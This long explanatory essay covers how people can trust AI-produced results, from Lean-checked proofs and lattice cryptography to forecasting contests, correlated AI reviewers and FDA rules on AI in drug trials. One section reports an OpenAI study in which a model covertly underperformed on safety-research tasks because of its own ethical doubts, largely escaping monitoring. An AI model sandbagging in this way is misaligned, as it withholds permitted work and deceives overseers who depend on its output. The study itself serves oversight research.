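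Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did such a reading for OpenAI's proof the day after the announcement and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker running time. Anthropic had left this comparison to AI. According to its paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other instances of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. The company kept the file with the formal statement short, however, so that a person could check it.

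Other researchers soon proved the result more simply. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs within two days, giving up some speed in the algorithm to make the argument easier to follow. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed a month later with an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. They used ChatGPT extensively but describe the main ideas as their own. Novaknown complained in late November that no person had confirmed either company's proof, but that matters less once people have a proof they can read from start to finish.

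These proofs guard against badly written definitions, which Lean does not. A second run of the checker would accept the same bad definition, while someone proving the result in ordinary mathematics starts from the textbook's definition. However, human readers miss errors that the checker would catch. László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired.

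OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refutes. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that they were unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication. They plan a version that people can read in full, followed by review meetings into 2027. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data".

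Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the new method to help. The result overturned an assumption behind hundreds of papers, but it will not speed up practical tasks such as scheduling airline crews.

### What the lattice proofs left for people to judge

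What a theorem means in practice matters more when governments have to act on it. They are adopting lattice cryptography because a large quantum computer could break the older methods. Lattice cryptography protects messages with problems that are hard to solve, such as finding the point closest to a given position in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers whose results were found by an internal Claude model and whose proofs were checked in Lean. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed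 power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential.

An official who knew only that a machine had verified an attack on lattice cryptography might have stopped the switch to it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue the switch. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

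Lean verified that the algorithm solves the problem in the paper. The panel still had to judge how much that problem differs from the ones protecting real messages, and whether attackers are likely to overcome the differences. The second judgement is a forecast, which no proof checker can verify. The Lean check made the panel's job easier, because the cryptographers could start from the theorem instead of spending months looking for a mistake in the proof.

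### Testing the answer instead of the reasoning

People can test a claim without knowing how an AI system arrived at it, provided that the claim implies something observable. For example, they can test whether a protein sticks to a virus or a patient recovers, even though no proof can establish either in advance. Such a test is informative if the system made the claim before anyone knew the result and if wrong claims usually fail the test.

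In November 2026 OpenAI reported such a test in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Specialised biology models had usually been used to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, a first step towards many drugs. OpenAI's general-purpose models did it by reasoning and writing code, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets.

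For a laboratory that tests everything, this is a useful success rate. If each design has an independent 11% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is

1 − (1 − 0.11)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

With 26 designs, the chance that at least one works rises to 95%. A hard target would need more, because designs for the same target tend to fail together. But anyone who trusted a single design would be wrong about eight times in nine. The models had already helped choose the candidates, so even the designs that failed had looked good enough to make.

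A low success rate also makes errors in the test matter more. Suppose the laboratory test detects 95% of proteins that bind but also gives a positive result for 5% of those that don't. If 11% of designs test positive, only about 7% of all designs bind, and roughly two in five positives are false. The 5% is invented, but the example shows why laboratories check a promising result with a different method before building on it.

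The protein designs are easy to test because a failed one costs a little money and harms nobody. The equivalent test for the AI-designed Alzheimer's drug is a clinical trial. Testing whether the drug binds in a dish is quicker, but binding is only a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for whether the drug helps patients. A quick test is a good substitute for understanding only when it measures roughly what the institution needs to know.

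### How a novice can judge an expert

People who can neither check a proof nor run a test usually fall back on judging the source. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how they could do this sensibly. He considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't assess directly. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that might help, and all of them change when the expert is an AI system.

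| Goldman's evidence | When the expert is an AI system |
|---|---|
| The arguments each side gives | Wrong answers can come with arguments as fluent as those for right ones |
| Agreement from other experts | Copies of one model may agree because they share its errors |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Test scores and evaluators' reports, for the version and tasks examined |
| Interests and biases | The developer's are fairly visible, but the effects of training may not be |
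| Past record | Often long and quick to collect, where the answers are known |

Goldman thought a novice who doesn't understand the arguments could still learn something from a debate between experts, for instance by noticing which expert answers objections quickly and smoothly. Quick, smooth answers are poor evidence that an AI is right. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI replied to people in under a second, and people barely noticed when its claims were wrong.

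He thought an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. After several correct predictions, the novice has good reason to trust the astronomer about the next one. An AI system can build such a record much faster than an astronomer, because people can give it thousands of questions in an afternoon.

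### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Durán and Formanek (2018) apply a similar idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. Some simulations involve too many calculations for any human to inspect all the relevant ones. Their starting point is reliabilism, Goldman's theory from the 1970s that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, just as people trust their eyesight without knowing much about the retina. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation reliably produces trustworthy ones.

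They propose four ways to establish this reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its output matches measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which means checking whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions. Researchers can also look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations and at the expertise of the people who built this one.

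The company with the Alzheimer's drug would find it hard to satisfy Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, even though that standard doesn't require anyone to follow the model's reasoning. The company's engineers might show that the code runs correctly and that the 70% cure rate holds under reasonable changes to the settings. But they would have no successful drug on this target to compare with the predictions, and no history of similar simulations that turned out to be right. By this standard, the FDA would therefore have little reason to accept the cure rate.

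*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) sets out the best-known objection to reliabilism, which is that any result belongs to many types of process at once. The process behind the Alzheimer's prediction can be described as a computer simulation, a simulation of a brain disease, or a simulation of a drug on a target that has never worked. Each of these types could have a different success rate. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 95% right. If 950 of the questions were routine and it got 98% of those right, it got only 19 of the 50 unusual ones right, or 38%. A user with an unusual question who relied on the 95% figure would greatly overestimate the chance that the answer was correct.

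Smart, James and colleagues (2020) object on moral grounds in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. A system that is usually right about whom to treat or whom to jail may justify its users' beliefs, but the people affected can still reasonably ask for the reasons behind the decision in their own case. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, focuses more on responsibility. According to a common philosophical view, scientists can rely on colleagues' work that they cannot check because the colleagues are answerable for it, but an AI system isn't answerable to anyone in that way.

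Reliability still matters despite both objections. Few patients would prefer a less accurate diagnosis because it came with a clearer explanation. Koskinen's worry is easier to address in medicine than in basic science, since a company that sells a drug is legally responsible for what it tells the FDA, whether a person or a model wrote it. The generality problem is harder because it affects how much evidence the record provides.

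### A record in forecasting

Forecasting contests produce unusually reliable records of accuracy. Forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the outcome can't be in an AI system's training data. The organisers score every forecast, so a forecaster can't show only the best ones.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, in which a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened gets 100 × ln p. The score is never above zero, and it is much lower when a confident forecast is wrong. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% would score −61 on average, and reporting 95% would score −93. Exaggerating therefore lowers the forecaster's average score, while it may help an AI system that is trying to persuade people.

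*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. On the scale above, a 20-point lead is the difference between giving the true outcome a probability of 61% and giving it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is too small to matter for almost any decision.

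Someone with a question like those in the contest therefore has good reason to take the bots' forecast about as seriously as the professionals', without reading the bots' reasoning. Establishing that trust took hundreds of forecasts, a neutral scorer and outcomes that arrived within months.

### Why records transfer poorly between tasks

The Alzheimer's company might build its simulation on a model that did well in the Metaculus contest. That result would show that the model is good at weighing public information about events in the near future, but whether a new drug will slow a disease over several years depends on biology that may not be in any published source. Human expertise is limited in the same way. Being good at forecasting the weather doesn't qualify someone to predict which drugs will work, though people may assume that someone who is so often right has good judgment about other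 things too.

An AI system's track record may also come from an earlier version of the system. Even with the same version, a different prompt or set of tools may change the answers.

An AI that has given 100 correct answers in a row could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. That rate might be acceptable for sorting candidate molecules but not for approving a drug that a million people will take. The risk is greater if the errors occur in the cases that matter most.

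A model may also underperform on certain kinds of work without telling anyone. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one case. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on a set of coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as research on improving AI capabilities. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. The company found that it was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but didn't find the exact cause.

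OpenAI would not have expected this from the earlier model's record. It would not have expected it from the new model's record on capabilities research either, because the two sets of tasks needed similar skills and most people would have put them in the same category. OpenAI found the gap by running matched tasks that differed in their framing. An institution that relies on a model for one kind of work has to test it on that kind of work, ideally with problems the model can't distinguish from the real ones.

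### Ten judges who make the same mistakes

Agreement among AI systems is easy to arrange. The Alzheimer's company could ask ten copies of a model to review its file and report that all ten approved. Goldman addresses this case in his discussion of agreement among experts, where he imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are equally certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so once a novice has heard the guru, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however many followers there are.

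Copies of a model are rarely such perfect followers, because their answers vary from one run to the next, but their errors may still be closely related. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 10% of bad files. Two independent judges would both approve a bad file 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both will approve it

0.1² + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.082

or 8.2% of the time. The second judge has caught fewer than one in five of the first judge's mistakes.

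Adding more of them doesn't help much. By the formula used earlier for repeated results, ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth about

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent judges. A thousand of them would be worth about 1.25, and no number could be worth more than that. If the correlation were only 0.2, ten judges would be worth about 3.6, so it is usually better to find a different kind of judge than to add another copy.

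Using models from several companies helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one public set of test results, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Companies train models on much of the same text, so a mistake common in the medical literature may turn up in all of them.

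The checks on the Exponential Time Hypothesis result were not equally independent. Anthropic's reviewers were instances of the same models that wrote the proof, so they could easily have misread the definitions in the same way. OpenAI's model reached the same running time separately, which is better evidence, though it had probably learned from many of the same papers. Lean's kernel doesn't rely on the literature and would have rejected an invalid step however many models approved it. Szeider could also misread a definition, but he is less likely than another copy of the model to make the same mistake.

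## Whether AI-designed drugs and AI models can replace part of a trial

The Alzheimer's company might concede that a panel of AI judges proves little but still argue that AI will make trials less necessary. Its argument would be that if AI designs better drugs, more of them will work, and a long trial will mostly keep good drugs from patients. A bolder argument is that an AI model could replace part of the trial, for example by predicting how patients would have done on a placebo.

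### The predicted backlog

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expects headlines later this decade such as "10 New Computationally Validated Drugs Discovered by One Company This Week". In Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes Ball's forecast that Americans will not benefit, because the FDA's approval backlog will be at a record high. Ball thinks a prominent start-up will threaten to move to a friendlier country, such as the United Arab Emirates. He expects the FDA to eventually clear the backlog in a way that many people consider reckless.

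Most of these drugs would probably be held up in trials before they reached the FDA's reviewers. Ten a week is 520 a year. By the agency's public figures, about 23% of drugs that enter human testing reach phase 3, and each phase 3 trial enrols 300 to 3,000 people. The company would therefore have about 120 drugs a year reaching phase 3, and would need 36,000 to 360,000 volunteers a year for those trials. Review takes much less time than the trials, and the FDA could hire more reviewers if review began to cause delays. Dropping the trials would make the reviewers' job harder, because they would have less evidence for telling which drugs are good.

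Tabarrok agrees with Ball and adds that the FDA now has a serious competitor in China, which produces more new drugs than Europe. But he attributes China's rise partly to better clinical trials. A country can approve drugs faster by cutting paperwork or starting trials sooner, without accepting weaker proof that the drugs work.

### Medicine as car repair

Tabarrok's more radical argument is that medicine should rely less on randomised trials as knowledge of the body grows, and become more like the work of a mechanic, who diagnoses a fault and then fixes it. Trials measure average effects, which matter less once doctors divide breast cancer into ten diseases and treat each patient differently.

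Nobody needed a randomised trial to see that insulin saved children with type 1 diabetes in the 1920s, because without it they almost always died. Mechanics can usually judge their repairs without a trial too, because cars don't get better by themselves, people designed every part, and the driver soon finds out whether the repair worked. But Alzheimer's patients decline over years and at different speeds, so a doctor who gives one of them a drug can't see how that patient would have done without it. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide mistakenly thought they had found the fault and fixed it.

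Tabarrok is right that averages can hide a useful drug. Suppose a drug helps one patient in ten and does nothing for the rest. A trial of all patients would show an average effect only a tenth as large as the effect in those it helps. Because the number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the effect size, that trial would need about 100 times as many patients as a trial of only those who benefit. If AI could identify those patients in advance, the randomised trial would be far cheaper, even with the cost of screening ten people to find each participant. Better knowledge of the disease is a reason to run smaller, more precise trials.

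In the shorter term, Tabarrok hopes AI will find new uses for old drugs, which doctors can prescribe without waiting for the FDA. His example is dexamethasone, which doctors began giving to Covid-19 patients within hours of the RECOVERY result. He estimates that a million people would probably have died if it had first needed new FDA trials. This is a good argument for letting doctors act on strong evidence without separate approval, but that evidence came from a large randomised trial, and an AI system's suggestion doesn't come with one. Old drugs are unusually easy to test because pharmacies already stock them and doctors know their common side effects, so the ones AI suggests would be good candidates for more trials like RECOVERY.

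### One-year trials and osteoporosis

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an interview that trials will get much faster as AI gets better at designing drugs, and might take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for outcomes.

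Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats whose ovaries they have removed. These rats lose bone much as women do, and they predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. (The FDA's public guide gives a much lower overall figure, 25–30%.) Even with such good predictions, osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo reports that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

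The trials are large because fractures are rare. Suppose 2% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone each year, and a new drug would cut that by a fifth. A trial needs about 840 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At an average of 1.8 fractures per 100 patients a year across both groups, that takes about 47,000 patient-years, or 12,000 patients followed for nearly four years. To finish in one year, the researchers would need to start with 47,000 patients. These numbers don't depend on how good the rat model or an AI model is.

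A high success rate does affect how much proof the FDA should require, and on this point Amodei has a better case than Teslo allows. If 90% of drugs that work pass their trials, along with 2.5% of those that don't, a success rate of 83.7% implies that about 93% of the drugs tested worked. When a drug is that likely to work, testing whether it prevents fractures will rarely change the FDA's decision. But regulators know about the 93% only because companies ran the trials, and companies would probably submit weaker drugs if the trials stopped.

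The trials also measure harm to the rest of the body, which a model of bone can't predict. Merck's odanacatib roughly halved hip and spine fractures in a trial of 16,000 women, but it also increased the risk of stroke, and the company abandoned it in 2016. A perfect AI prediction of the drug's effect on fractures would have supported approval, because it would not have covered strokes.

Teslo also wants to speed up trials, but by changing institutions. She would use more surrogate endpoints, such as bone density, which took 12 years of work to get through FDA qualification. She cites a study of cancer research in which each year cut from a drug's time to market was associated with 7% to 23% more investment. Faster trials have a real benefit, but surrogates can be misleading. In a 1990 trial, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% without significantly reducing spinal fractures,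 and fractures elsewhere increased.

Her other main proposal carries less risk. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them, and researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that sites there start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as sites in the United States. AI developers would also benefit, because their models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals and need much more data from people. The proposal would relax the rules on starting a trial without changing what a company must prove before it sells a drug.

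### Asking what each requirement is for

In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Epstein and Niazi propose a rule for deciding which parts of a trial to drop. Every major requirement should have a stated uncertainty to resolve. The FDA should accept a validated model, a laboratory analysis or a smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

They illustrate the rule with two extremes. One is a biosimilar, a near copy of a biological drug already on the market. Laboratories can compare the two molecules in such detail that another efficacy trial may add little, and in October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping that trial for most biosimilars. The other is the Alzheimer's drug, whose target nobody has shown to matter in patients. The table applies their rule to both.

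| Uncertainty | Biosimilar | Alzheimer's drug on an untested target |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the intended molecule? | Laboratory comparison | Laboratory tests |
| What dose should patients take? | Copy the original and check blood levels | Early trials in people |
| Does acting on the target help? | The original drug's trials have shown it | Randomised trial |
| What are the common harms? | Mostly known, with a check for immune reactions | Randomised trial |
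| What are the rare harms? | Monitoring after approval | Monitoring after approval |

This rule is a sensible way to remove trials that doctors and regulators require only out of habit. But a list of known uncertainties leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Before CAST, few experts would have listed "the drug may double the death rate" as an open question. A trial that counts deaths will detect such an effect even if nobody expected it, but a model built to answer a particular question usually won't. So the rule is safest for drugs like biosimilars, which are nearly identical to drugs that patients have taken for years.

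Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to test their models against real patients' outcomes, rather than against other models, and to show reviewers the models' training data and known failures.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

If AI-designed drugs succeeded much more often than others, the FDA could reasonably start with a higher prior for them. The best-known early count, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, found that 21 of 24 drugs from AI-focused companies had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. The 88% phase 1 rate is higher than the FDA's usual figure of about 70%, but phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug. With only ten drugs in phase 2, the true success rate there could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes the usual 33%.

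More informative results have arrived since then, but still too few to estimate the phase 3 success rate reliably. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of 18 November 2026.

| Drug and disease | What AI did | Latest result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds for a known target | Phase 3: clear or almost clear skin in 69–71%, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in March 2027 |
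| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2a: lung capacity up 98 mL on the top dose, down 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Two phase 3 trials under way | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing compound | Phase 2: early signs of improvement on scans did not last | Dropped in May 2025 |

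Zasocitinib is the clearest success. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an existing drug with the same target. This is good evidence that better molecular design can help patients, but it may not be evidence about AI. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug". The target was also low-risk, since deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking it works.

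These trials also show that a very effective drug needs few patients to prove that it works. Researchers can detect the difference between 70% and 12% with only about a dozen patients in each group. Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, tested it in trials with nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The extra patients mainly help reveal harms and show who benefits. If 2,000 of them took the drug and none had a particular reaction, as many as one in 670 future patients could still have it. Psoriasis patients may take the pill for decades, and some drugs that block related proteins were on the market for years before researchers found that they raise the risk of heart attacks and cancer.

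Rentosertib is a better test of AI because both the target and the molecule came from AI. Its phase 2a trial, designed mainly to test safety, lasted 12 weeks and split 71 patients between placebo and three dosing schedules. Judging by the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a difference in lung capacity as impressive as the one between the top dose and placebo about one time in 15. The top dose was also the best of the three, which makes a lucky result more likely. The company was right to go on to a larger trial rather than rely on this result.

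Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, announced in September that the first patient had been dosed in what it called the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was first depends on the definition, because AIAIAI.FYI records that GB-0895's phase 3 programme had dosed a patient in January. The trial is a useful check on Amodei's forecast. Each patient takes rentosertib or a placebo for a year, but the main results are not due for about three years, according to the registry. The researchers have to find about 320 patients with a rare disease at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics, and AI's role in designing the drug doesn't make that quicker.

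### The FDA's seven steps

AI can also help within a trial, by measuring results or deciding how to treat participants. FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes judging such uses by whether there is enough evidence to trust the model in a particular context of use, rather than in general. The context of use is the specific question the model addresses and the role its output plays in answering it.

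The required evidence depends on model risk. This risk rises with model influence (how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence) and with decision consequence (how much harm a wrong answer could do). A company should rate the two separately.

The FDA illustrates this with a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants so that they can go home. The FDA works through only the first three steps, and the rest of the last column continues the example.

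| Step | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the question | Which participants don't need to stay in hospital? |
| 2 | Defines the context of use | The model alone decides, from lab values and other baseline data |
| 3 | Assesses the model risk | High influence and high consequence, so high risk |
| 4 | Plans how to establish credibility | Test the model on participants from a different trial |
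| 5 | Carries out the plan | Count the reactions the model failed to predict |
| 6 | Reports the results and any changes to the plan | Give the miss rate with its margin of error |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate | Use it, add safeguards or reject it |

Step 4 is where a persuasive model could fail. Even if the model correctly marked as high risk all 20 participants in the test data who had the reaction, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. If the new trial has 1,000 participants and 5% of them will have the reaction, the model might send seven of those 50 home. To get the likely maximum below one, the company would need test data with about 200 reactions, which means around 4,000 earlier participants. Few companies would have that many before phase 3.

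The company has other options at step 7. It could collect more data, change the model or reduce the model's influence. For example, a doctor could review each of the model's decisions to send a participant home. If most reactions happen early, everyone could also stay for the first few hours. In the FDA's second example, a manufacturer uses AI to check that vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could still harm patients, but the FDA rates the risk as medium because the model isn't the only check.

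When people and a model share a decision, the FDA wants the company to test how well they perform together. This matters because a doctor who approves whatever the model recommends does not actually reduce its influence.

The framework sets no pass mark for models. The criteria should be stricter when the risk is higher, but the company and the FDA agree on them, preferably before the company tests the model. The framework excludes drug discovery, so the FDA would not use it to assess how the Alzheimer's company's AI system designed the molecule. It would apply to the simulated patients, because the company wants to use them as proof of efficacy. They would be the only evidence for a decision that could expose millions of people to a useless or harmful drug, so the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision would both be high. Since no patient data exist for this target, the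 obvious way to lower the model's influence would be to run a trial.

The framework also doesn't cover companies' use of AI to write an application, provided that this use doesn't affect safety, quality or the reliability of study results. AI could therefore make an application much more persuasive without any check under the seven steps.

The framework is only a set of recommendations, and the FDA still called it a draft in April 2026, 15 months after publishing it. Several officials in charge of the agency's AI plans have since left, including Makary and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the draft lists as a contact, says it is unclear who now leads this work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

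### AIM-NASH and the reading of liver biopsies

Regulators have already accepted one AI tool for a narrow job inside trials. AIM-NASH, made by the American company PathAI, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. The European Medicines Agency qualified the tool in March 2025. The FDA qualified it that December, the first time it had done so for an AI drug development tool. Once a tool is qualified, any company can use it for the stated purpose without justifying it again for each drug.

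Pathologists grade fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring by eye, and they often disagree. In a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, agreement between readers on inflammation was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Trials therefore often pay several experts to read each biopsy. AIM-NASH software proposes the scores, and one pathologist accepts or rejects them.

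PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. In the validation study, which Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*, researchers first checked that the software gave consistent scores when they scanned the same slides again. Pathologists then scored biopsies from completed trials with and without the software, and a separate panel of experts provided the reference scores. When pathologists used AIM-NASH, their scores were closer to the panel's for inflammation and swollen cells, and no worse for fat and scarring.

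More consistent biopsy readings can make a trial much smaller without lowering its standard of proof. Suppose a drug resolves the disease in 30% of patients and a placebo does so in 15%, but readers misclassify 20% of biopsies in both directions. The trial will record rates of 38% and 29%, shrinking the 15-point effect to nine. If AI cuts misclassification to 10%, the recorded rates will be 34% and 22%, a 12-point gap that takes about half as many patients to detect. These error rates are invented, but reducing misclassification would also reduce the number of patients needed at other rates.

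The validation is limited because the panel's scores are still human opinions of a biopsy, and a biopsy is a surrogate for liver failure and death. AIM-NASH can make the surrogate more precise, but it can't show that a drug that improves the biopsy will keep patients alive.

### Predicting what would have happened on placebo

A model can also reduce the number of patients by predicting how each one would do without the drug. The safe way to do this keeps the randomised control group. Before the trial starts, the model forecasts every participant's result on placebo, and the statisticians adjust for those forecasts when they compare the groups. If the forecasts have a correlation of r with what happens, the trial needs about

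(1 − r²) × the usual number of patients

A trial can need fewer patients if its analysis adjusts for a model's predictions of each patient's outcome. If those predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcomes, the trial would need a quarter fewer patients. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind from the company Unlearn. A bad model does little damage, because random assignment spreads its errors evenly between the two groups. If the correlation is zero, the trial needs as many patients as it would without the model.

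The more ambitious method drops the control group and compares treated patients with the forecasts. Any error in the forecasts then becomes an error in the drug's estimated effect. Suppose Alzheimer's patients on placebo would decline by 1.5 points over the trial, but the model predicts 2. A useless drug would appear to prevent half a point of decline, slightly more than lecanemab did in its successful trial. When a disease progresses slowly and a drug has a modest effect, a small error in the forecast can be as large as the benefit the company hopes to prove.

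### The 2026 pilots

In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a plan to try out AI in early trials. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) suggests that AI could help recruit patients, choose doses, spot safety problems and decide which drugs should move on to phase 2. The notice describes the programme as a proposal and names no companies, although some vendors' websites say the FDA has already chosen ten.

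Almost 240 organisations replied, and several could not tell what the pilot was for. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the biotechnology trade group BIO asked whether the FDA mainly wanted to promote AI or to receive trial data in real time. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy thought the proposed three to six months was too short. One measure the FDA is considering is whether better early decisions lead to fewer failures in late trials, and the pilot is certainly too short for that because those failures would take years to appear.

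The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, asked the FDA to hold its own AI tools to the standards it sets for companies and to have people review the tools' output before it influences a decision. The agency already uses a language model called Elsa to summarise reports. Human review matters most if the company under review uses a similar model, since similar models tend to make the same errors.

A second pilot goes further by letting companies offer medical devices to patients before the FDA has authorised them. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* works alongside a new Medicare scheme that pays for managing chronic conditions such as diabetes, back pain and depression. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules while clinics in that scheme use its device. These rules can include those requiring authorisation before sale and those on informed consent in research.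 In return, the manufacturer collects data on patients' outcomes and is expected to apply for authorisation later. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

In July the FDA (2026) named the first participant in TEMPO, Dexcom, whose glucose-monitoring programme gives people with or at risk of diabetes AI-generated insights and advice. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, lists three more, Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI. One generative AI product, Limbic's Unpacked, is nevertheless on the market through TEMPO, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should regulate these devices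 in general.

TEMPO resembles accelerated approval in that patients get the product before the proof comes in. The lower standard is easier to defend here because the FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk, and doctors supervise the patients' treatment. Companies must also show a "reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit", propose performance goals and a plan for analysing the data, and give a date for applying for authorisation.

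But the FDA's list of useful information doesn't include a control group, which matters a great deal for conditions like depression because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do. Suppose patients' scores on a depression questionnaire would improve by 5 points in three months without the device and by 5.5 with it. The company would report an improvement of 5.5 points, and nobody could tell from its data that the device had contributed only half a point. Clinics could measure the device's contribution cheaply by randomly choosing which patients get it immediately and which get it three months later.

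## How courts and security agencies have handled AI findings

A judge is less able than the FDA to wait for better evidence. At trial, each side offers the evidence it has, and the judge must decide whether the jury sees it. American federal judges decide this under the Federal Rules of Evidence. In 2023, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules began considering whether the rules were adequate to deal with AI.

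### The gap in the rules on expert evidence

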